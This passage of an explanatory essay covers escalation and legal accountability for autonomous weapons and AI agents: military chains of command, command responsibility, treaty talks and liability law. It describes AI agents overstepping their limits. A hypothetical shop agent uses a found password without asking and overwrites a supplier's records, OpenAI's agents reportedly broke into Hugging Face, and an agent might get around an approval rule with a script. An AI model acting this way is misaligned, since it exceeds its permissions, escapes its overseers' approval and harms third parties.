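1. Find the time at which waiting becomes expensive. The shop opens at 9:00, so the agent sets its limit at 8:30.
2. Pass the question to anyone else with the authority to answer it. The supplier's support desk can restore the feed or permit the login. The shop's night assistant can do neither.
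3. Proceed on silence only if the principal agreed to this beforehand and had the power to approve the act. The login fails both tests.
4. Otherwise, hold while the present state is stable. Blank pages lose few sales at three in the morning.
5. When time runs out, complete or reverse any half-finished step, whichever the agent has permission to do and will cause less harm. Then move to the safest state that existing permissions allow, which here means the notice.
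6. Report what happened, and check that the facts and approvals are still current before resuming.

If the manager wakes at 8:50 and replies "just log in", the notice stays up. If the supplier replies instead and permits the login, the agent can switch the feed back on before the shop opens.

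## How a military chain of command handles doubtful cases

Armed forces have the most complete existing system for escalating doubtful cases. A soldier in doubt can ask a superior, who can ask the next one up, and if one of them dies or loses contact, a known successor takes over. The shop's agent had only one manager to ask, and had to rely on its fallback if the manager was asleep and didn't answer. Autonomous weapons now have to fit into the military system.

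### Who may decide what

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. For example, a government may forbid its pilots to bomb a bridge they could lawfully destroy, because its own army will need it next month.

The rules also leave some decisions to the soldier on the spot and reserve others, usually those where a mistake would do the most damage, for a higher commander or a minister. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and had received approval for all of them. The requirement may still have prevented some strikes, because officers who know that a strike needs the secretary's approval may drop weak proposals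 themselves.

A unit that wants to do more than its rules allow must ask for permission. NATO forces send a standard message that names the rule they want and gives their reasons, and a headquarters with the authority to grant it replies in a standard format. Intelligence staff deal with doubts about facts, and only a superior can settle doubts about the mandate. For doubts about the law, Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders.

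While the unit waits, it may still defend itself. Under the US standing rules of engagement, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, with necessary and proportionate force. The commander can do this without waiting for an answer, although frightened people can misjudge hostile intent. Designers could leave this permission out of an unmanned weapon, unless nearby troops depended on it for cover.

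Military law mostly resolves a soldier's doubts about an order in favour of obedience. The US *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders has a defence only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

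A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners because it is manifestly unlawful, but can usually rely on a superior's word that a building is a barracks. A soldier who doubts whether a target is civilian must presume that it is and hold fire, but is also expected to presume that orders are lawful and obey them. These presumptions are compatible only if the superior has checked the target and will answer for the order. An autonomous weapon has no exception for manifestly unlawful orders unless its designers build one in.

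### Two people digging beside a road

Suppose a patrol is watching a road at night. Under its rules of engagement, the patrol leader may fire in self-defence, the company commander may approve attacks on identified fighters in open country, and only the battalion commander may approve an attack within 200 metres of a house.

At 21:10 a patrol's sentry with a thermal sight sees two people digging beside the road, 600 metres away and about 80 metres from a farmhouse. Supply trucks are due on the road at 06:00. The two may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Nobody is threatening the patrol, so its leader has no case for self-defence. He radios the company commander and reports what the sentry can see, that no weapon is visible, and how close the house is.

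The company commander has no authority to approve an attack so near a house. She passes the question to battalion headquarters and asks for a drone in the meantime. At 21:25 the drone's camera shows a long tool and a plastic container. The intelligence officer reports that two bombs exploded on this road last month, but that local farmers often irrigate at night. The legal adviser says that people lose their protection while they plant a bomb, but that a shovel and a container do not establish that these two are planting one.

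The battalion commander refuses permission to fire. He tells the patrol to keep watching, holds the trucks back and arranges for engineers to check the road at first light. If the two people pick up rifles and aim at the patrol, its leader may open fire without calling anyone.

The battalion commander's main advantage over the sentry was that he could stop the trucks. With no trucks on the road, holding fire carried little risk even if the two were planting a bomb (though they might come back another night). A weapon circling overhead with a fixed threshold could only have attacked or held off. Escalation is often useful because a person higher up can change the situation as well as judge it.

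The patrol could get an answer in minutes because its leader already knew whom to call, and each officer already knew the limits of the authority that a superior had delegated. The radio log and the drone's video would let an investigator reconstruct who knew what, and when. Anyone in the chain could be punished, for example the patrol leader for firing without cause, or the battalion commander for approving an attack on people he believed were farmers.

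A company could give a software agent a named superior, written limits and a log, but it would have to direct the threat of punishment at the people around the agent.

The way a chain of command keeps its records can also influence its decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the US memorandum on counter-drone equipment assigns each hurdle to approval an owner, a deadline and an escalation route, and requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation. The memorandum covers the equipment, not the rules for using it. But an official who must write a justification only when refusing has a reason to approve. Similarly, people in the labelling experiment corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took effort.

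### When everyone in the chain is wrong

None of this helps much when nobody has a doubt to escalate. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026), Ramos recalls commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

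Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Men who have just heard that the enemy is close are likely to mistake anything that moves for the enemy, much as two cameras can mistake the same shovel for a rifle. Ramos also had the authority to decide for himself, so in his account he did not ask a superior who might have known where the other Rangers were.

Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer intent from context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where conditions are less confusing. His experience supports the case for such software better than the case against letting a machine decide. It shows that a trained officer with good equipment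 can get such a decision badly wrong, but not that a machine would have done worse. The clearest benefit of having a human decide was that an officer accepted responsibility at once.

A larger chain of command can fail too. In October 2015 a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. A minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of their target. The headquarters had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. The charity phoned during the attack, but its message took 17 minutes to reach people who understood the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

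Software would have compared the two sets of coordinates instantly. A chain of command could therefore use software to flag a strike as doubtful and block it until someone explained the match, without letting the software choose targets.

### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

When soldiers commit a war crime, their commander may be guilty as well. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, to prevent breaches, and to report or punish those that happen. Article 86 does not absolve superiors of a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that he was committing it or was going to, and they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

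Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can hold a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by the commander's forces. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective command and control over the forces, and that the crimes resulted from a failure to control them properly. The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to. The commander must then have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for investigation.

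Command responsibility is liability for an omission. A commander who orders a massacre is guilty of the massacre itself, and so is one who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. Liability is harder to assign when the weapon kills civilians and nobody intended it.

| What a prosecutor must show | With a soldier | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A subordinate | A person who receives orders and can disobey them | A piece of equipment |
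| A crime by the subordinate | The soldier meant to kill a civilian | Software has no intent that a criminal court recognises, so there may be no crime |
| The commander knew or should have known | Earlier abuses, threats or complaints gave warning | Test results gave an error rate, which does not identify the strike that will go wrong |
| The commander failed to prevent it | He could have trained, supervised or removed the soldier | He could have restricted the weapon or kept it on the ground |
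| Or failed to punish it | He could have had the soldier arrested | He has nobody to punish |

The second row shows the most serious problem. If the machine has committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one, however careless he was.

A commander who knows a weapon's error rate can know that it will attack civilians without knowing which ones. Suppose a weapon attacks everyone it classifies as a fighter, and it wrongly classifies 2% of civilians as fighters. If it scans 100 civilians and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A commander who releases it over a crowded market knows well enough that it will kill civilians, and a court could treat the deaths as the result of his own attack.

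This route is unavailable at lower risks. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Most commentators think this excludes someone who merely takes an unreasonable risk. A commander who carelessly accepted a 10% chance of killing a family might face discipline at home but would probably not be guilty under the Statute.

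### The accountability gap and the replies to it

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses this difficulty to argue against autonomous weapons. He assumes that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asks who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills people who should have been spared.

The programmers are not to blame if they warned users about the weapon's limits, and a system that learns may act in ways that they could neither predict nor control. The more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame its choices on the commander who ordered it into battle. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them but who are not mature enough to bear full responsibility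 themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

One reply is that whoever deploys the weapon is accountable for what it does. The commander chose to launch it knowing that it might make mistakes, so making him bear the consequences does not seem unfair. States largely accept this principle. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on proposals from states and a workshop with 27 legal experts. They found wide agreement that IHL lets people rely on autonomous functions to some extent, but also that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

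States and experts seem to agree that users need some knowledge of how a weapon works and how it will behave in its surroundings. But Bruun and colleagues found different views on how much users must be able to foresee, and how long before the attack. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to prove that a commander fell short. A commander who receives a weapon with a misleading manual may also end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that somebody else made years earlier.

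Another reply is that the state is responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including launching a weapon, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This generally doesn't require proof that an individual had criminal intent. In principle, this closes the accountability gap, but victims can rarely sue a foreign state. After Kunduz, the United States gave the families a condolence payment of $6,000 for each person killed. State liability also does little to deter individual officers, because they don't pay the compensation themselves.

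Finally, human units also leave gaps in accountability. The US military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz but prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Ramos's mistake was not a crime either. If Sparrow's test for a just war required somebody to blame for every wrongful death, no war fought by human soldiers would pass it.

This last reply is a good objection to Sparrow's premise, but it doesn't remove the worry. Some wrongful killings by soldiers are accidents and others are crimes, and the threat of prosecution deters at least some of the crimes. When a machine chooses the target, nearly all the wrongful killings look like accidents. Investigators can question a gunship's crew and learn why they fired, whereas an autonomous weapon may leave only a classification score. One faulty program can also repeat a mistake across hundreds of weapons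 before anyone investigates.

Armed forces could narrow the gap by recording who approved each launch, what area, duration and kinds of target they approved, and what they knew about the weapon's error rate. A court could then examine the commander's own act and state of mind, so the prosecutor would not have to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The glossary of its 2023 edition defines about 18 terms, but not the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity that dates from the 2012 edition. The vagueness has a purpose, since a ship under attack by thirty missiles needs different oversight from a patrol in a village. But an officer cannot tell from the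 phrase alone how much judgment the directive requires.

The directive is more definite about who must approve a new autonomous weapon. Three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the forces receive the weapon. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people who are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the place of use requires a new review. Senior officials therefore settle much of the doubt about a weapon years before an officer of much lower rank launches it.

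Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects under the supervision of an operator who can stop the weapon. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for any weapon. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a military version of the shop's agent that broke into enemy servers.

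These rules may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so a later edition may have replaced the 2023 wording. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the timing worried Democrats in Congress, who suspect the administration of wanting to weaken safety procedures and human input.

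Researchers disagree about what the update should contain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones as well as the drones themselves. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) prefers a more modest revision. The wider definition seems right for accountability. CSIS reports that a single drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who makes the decision. Any of them can notice a problem and raise a doubt. If software takes over most of these jobs, most of those people are gone, even if each drone still attacks only what it is ordered to attack.

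KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the survey in October 2026. Six officials had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment.

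Ten projects cannot represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that is not binding. The answers about monitoring still matter for command responsibility, because commanders can learn a weapon's real error rate only if someone keeps measuring it. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify who oversees what, but had not carried them out by October 22.

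Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

The command is still a plan. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that Hegseth's memo sets a target of October 1, 2027. The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to approve the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. The work so far concerns strategy, money and procurement. If one command supplies the weapons and another uses them, somebody will have to decide which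 commander is accountable for a fault the supplier knew about and the user did not.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Most states want an international treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 of them supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and other weapons, held their five-yearly review in Geneva. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that they agreed on another two years of work, in which government experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, but they have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

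The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty and also blames the United States for helping to weaken earlier drafts. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports.

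The ICRC regretted the outcome. Its main legal concern is that users may be unable to predict or limit what an autonomous weapon does, and so cannot be sure of protecting civilians. It therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, in addition to a ban on those that target people.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that armies will make autonomous weapons part of their normal practice before any law exists, and that accountability for violations will erode. The UN human rights office fears that without a ban, armed groups and criminals will find such weapons increasingly easy to get.

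The United States and Russia have argued for years that IHL already applies to these weapons and that new rules are unnecessary or premature. American diplomats have added that better sensors and guidance could spare civilians, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. Draft language in Geneva reflected the same view, since it would have the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Military competition also matters, and CSIS argues that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine and that the United States cannot keep pace by deliberating.

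States that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons are right that attacking civilians is already illegal, whatever the weapon. Their case is weaker on accountability, because existing law on commanders assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a weapon can't. A new legal instrument could address this problem without a ban by requiring a named person to approve each deployment within stated limits of place, time and target. These states might accept such a rule, since their armies already record similar approvals for other strikes.

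States that want more can negotiate elsewhere, as they did after disappointing talks under the same convention. Those negotiations produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

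## Who answers when a company or user is behind the agent

A supplier whose server is damaged by a shop's agent needs someone to sue. Suppose the agent logged in with the password it had found, without asking the manager, and switched the feed back on. The password gave it access to the whole server, and one of its commands also overwrote the supplier's order records. Restoring the data cost the supplier $30,000, and it lost $20,000 in sales while its system was down.

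So far the shop has been both principal and deployer. To distinguish the possible defendants, suppose instead that an AI company developed the agent, a web-services firm installed it and chose its permissions, and the shop was only the user. The supplier can't sue the agent, because the agent is not a legal person and has no money.

### Attributing the act is easier than proving fault

The *Restatement*'s commentary treats programs as tools of the people who use them, so the supplier can argue that the login was the shop's own act. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that this treatment hurts companies, because they cannot claim that a tool was acting for its own purposes.

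A person who causes harm with a tool isn't always liable for it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning, for example, usually isn't liable for hitting the car in front. Likewise, if a claim requires fault, attributing an agent's action to its supplier isn't enough by itself to make the supplier liable.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law on electronic signatures, has a similar rule, but the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that it applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If these laws governed the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman could not escape it merely because software had agreed to it, but he could still argue that the agent had no authority to agree.

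Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) to show that companies answer for their AI. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It held Air Canada liable for negligence because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision binds no other court. A supplier suing over an agent's actions could cite it to attribute those actions to the company behind the agent, but would still have to prove negligence.

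### The shop

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury, as a former Federal Trade Commission official told a congressional panel (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

For the precautions, American lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It is careless to skip a precaution if

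B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a question to the manager costs $5, and one login in 100 with a found password does $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $500. Someone was careless not to make the agent ask.

It is harder to show that the shop was careless. The manager said "Get the pages working", which is what most people would tell a repairer, and relied on the web-services firm for the settings. The supplier can argue that one more sentence in the instruction would have kept the agent off other companies' machines, but a court may not expect a shopkeeper to think of that.

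The supplier could have avoided this problem if an employee had logged in. Employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and trained them carefully. Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not currently cover AI systems, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a person with legal duties.

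Yao would protect the shop even if courts did reason by analogy with people. Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the methods to the agent to a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. But the law can excuse the client because the victim can sue the contractor, and nobody can sue the agent. The analogy could also reward users for paying less attention to how the agent works. Yao would therefore make the developer or deployer liable in the contractor's place, and hold it against users if they knowingly grant very broad powers.

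The supplier would face two other problems in any negligence claim. Many American courts do not award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so recovering the $20,000 in lost sales may depend on whether the court treats the overwritten records as damaged property. The supplier may also have been careless itself if it issued a password that gave access to everything and never disabled it.

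### The firm that set up the agent

The web-services firm is the easiest party to hold accountable because it installs agents professionally, chose the permissions, and could easily have required approval for remote logins. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*, an opinion column, argues that an organisation that gives an agent unrestricted write access to live databases, with no approval gates or monitoring, has made a business decision and should take responsibility for the consequences.

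The claim could still fail on causation. If the firm had set an ask rule and the agent got around it with a script, a stricter setting might have made no difference. The firm would also have a stronger defence if it had followed the developer's recommended settings, or if the shop had insisted on fewer prompts.

### The developer

The developer probably has the most money, but the claim against it is the hardest to prove. Weil explains that a plaintiff must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model, when even developers cannot verify that a model is aligned. The developer also holds much of the evidence.

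Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it was. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, so a developer can hardly call such an action unforeseeable. But the same statements help the developer on causation, because a supplier who blames a missing safeguard must show that it would probably have worked.

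Product liability offers another route, if the agent is a product. Software in the United States has mostly escaped such claims, partly because it is intangible and does most of its harm outside the physical world, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go forward, without deciding whether the product was defective. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

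Product liability for faulty designs is only partly "strict", although people often describe it that way. Strict liability means that the victim need not prove fault. Hyperdimensional points out that the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on products weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, much as a negligence claim would. The supplier would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and could point to coding agents that already ask by default before they run an unforeseen command.

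The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect, their damage and the causal link, but not that anyone was careless. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

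None of this would help the supplier, even if it were in Europe. The directive compensates individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. If the agent had erased a customer's family photographs, she might have a claim, but the supplier would have to rely on national negligence law.

Finding a defendant is harder when the agent hands part of the job to other companies' agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that product law assumes a manufacturer selected the components in advance, but an agent may select another agent during the task. The web-services firm might not know which agent logged in. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that trace these handovers. This seems right, because any rule for dividing fault among three developers depends on being able to reconstruct what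 each agent did.

### Hacking laws and an intruder without intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims by anyone who loses at least $5,000, and the supplier's loss meets that threshold. But the Act applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at the shop, the firm or the AI company knew about the login. The Act also expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design, which further protects the developer.

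Treating the agent as a tool helps the supplier attribute the login to the shop, but it makes the shop's intent harder to prove. An employee's knowledge can often count as the employer's, but a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the shop, even if the agent's written reasoning includes "this password belongs to someone else". A prosecutor would have the same difficulty and would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

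The legal position changes when someone plans the access. Baker McKenzie describes a case where a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts and was disguised as a human visitor. A district court found the marketplace likely to succeed under federal and Californian law and issued a provisional order stopping the agent. The court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. By June 2026 the order was on hold pending an appeal. Unlike the customers in that case, who had their own accounts, the shop had only a password of unknown origin.

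### The suits against OpenAI

The intent requirement is central to a suit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. The suit concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed the platform's computers or caused someone else to, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems but calls the suit "completely without merit", so the main factual dispute may be about what the company knew and when.

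LASST relies on California's AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. The law, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence. LASST infers that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. That inference seems too quick, because removing a defence does not prove the claim, and LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Baker McKenzie notes that the statute also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

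In the supplier's case, the developer could not argue that it owes nothing because the agent made its own decision, but it could argue that nobody would have foreseen a website-repair agent breaking into another company's server, or that the web-services firm had removed its safeguards. The argument about foreseeability comes close to restating the forbidden defence. Courts will have to decide how much evidence of surprising behaviour they can hear before the ban on that defence loses its effect.

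LASST has another difficulty. California's computer-crime statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer, and nobody hacked LASST, so the nonprofit is suing under the state's unfair competition law instead. It claims that it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this one could succeed. The unfair competition law does not provide damages, but LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated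 that it would not. The supplier owns its server, so it would not need to rely on the unfair competition law.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took a different legal approach when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. A claim about misleading statements does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

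On September 28 Uthmeier cited the break-ins in a motion for a temporary order. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors, or marketing it as safe. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports the legal argument that a state enforcing this kind of statute has to show only that it will probably win, not prove irreparable harm. Even on that test, the request to stop the advertising looks much stronger than the request to stop the research, because developing a model in California is far removed from misleading consumers in Florida.

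Dickinson Wright's November 9 review of both suits reports allegations and OpenAI's replies, but no ruling in either case. OpenAI admits less than the plaintiffs allege. It admits that its agents broke in, but not that the company knew in advance, broke the law or was careless.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change what prosecutors and victims must prove. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a press release republished by Targeted News Service. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its terms. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to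 implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders.

A user's liability could depend on whose recklessness counts, the user's or the software's. In an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley writes of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which suggests that he means the user's. On that reading, the shop's manager would probably not be liable, because the manager asked for an ordinary repair. The developer would be more exposed, because almost any capable coding agent can log in to a server and its maker has reason to know that. The case against the developer would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

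Participants in the congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring a failure on the developer's side, but "had reason to know" is a low standard for a crime that could lead to prison. That standard would be easier to defend in the civil part of the bill. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so the bill may not become law in any form.

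### What a contract can shift

The senators are trying to make developers liable, but Dickinson Wright reports that at least one major AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a term cannot remove the supplier's rights, because the supplier never agreed to it. It affects how the defendants divide the bill. Suppose a court assigns 10% of the fault to the supplier, 10% to the shop, 50% to the web-services firm and 30% to the developer. The supplier bears $5,000 of its $50,000 loss itself. The shop owes it $5,000, the firm $25,000 and the developer $15,000. If the firm has also promised to reimburse the developer for claims like this, it ends up paying $40,000. (Words like "solely responsible" may not amount to such a promise, which lawyers usually spell out.)

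The firm may not have $40,000. If it goes bankrupt before paying anyone, the supplier can recover only $20,000 in states where each defendant pays just its own share. In states that let a victim collect everything from any one defendant, the supplier can recover the full $45,000 from the developer, whose claim against the firm is worthless. A clause that moves liability to a small customer may therefore protect the developer less than it appears to.

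These disclaimers can also be challenged on grounds of fairness and incentives. Sellers of physical goods once used similar ones, until courts refused to enforce them against consumers who had no chance to negotiate. Software companies still use them. A business customer can protect itself better than a consumer can, but the web-services firm cannot inspect or retrain the model. Making the firm pay for the model's mistakes does not give the people who could correct them a reason to do so.

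### How the record changes the case

In the events described so far, the agent never asked. If there were a record of it asking, most of the liability could shift from one defendant to another.

| What the record shows | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The developer gave the agent no way to ask | Supports a claim of defective design, since other agents can ask |
| The manager approved "Run remote command to restore the product pages?" | Little evidence against the manager, more against whoever designed the prompt |
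| The manager read the full warning and replied "just log in" | Strong evidence of carelessness by the shop, and of intent under hacking laws |
| Nobody answered, and the agent logged in anyway | Points to whoever chose the fallback |
| The manager had switched approvals off | Increases the shop's share, but may not excuse the developer |
| The developer kept no usable log | A court may assume that the log would have hurt the developer |

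An ignored warning matters most under the hacking laws, because it can establish intent. If a manager learns from the agent's request that the server belongs to someone else and that nobody has permitted the login, telling the agent to go ahead is much like logging in herself. Her approval could also expose her to prosecution, while a manager who never saw a warning would face little risk of it.

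Switching approvals off is less serious. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed that wrongdoing was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who switches approvals off because he is tired of prompts has not done that. Yao would count an informed and specific choice of autonomous mode against the user, in proportion to the risk, but would not treat it as permission for every legally serious act. Software that showed one general warning at installation could still be defective in design.

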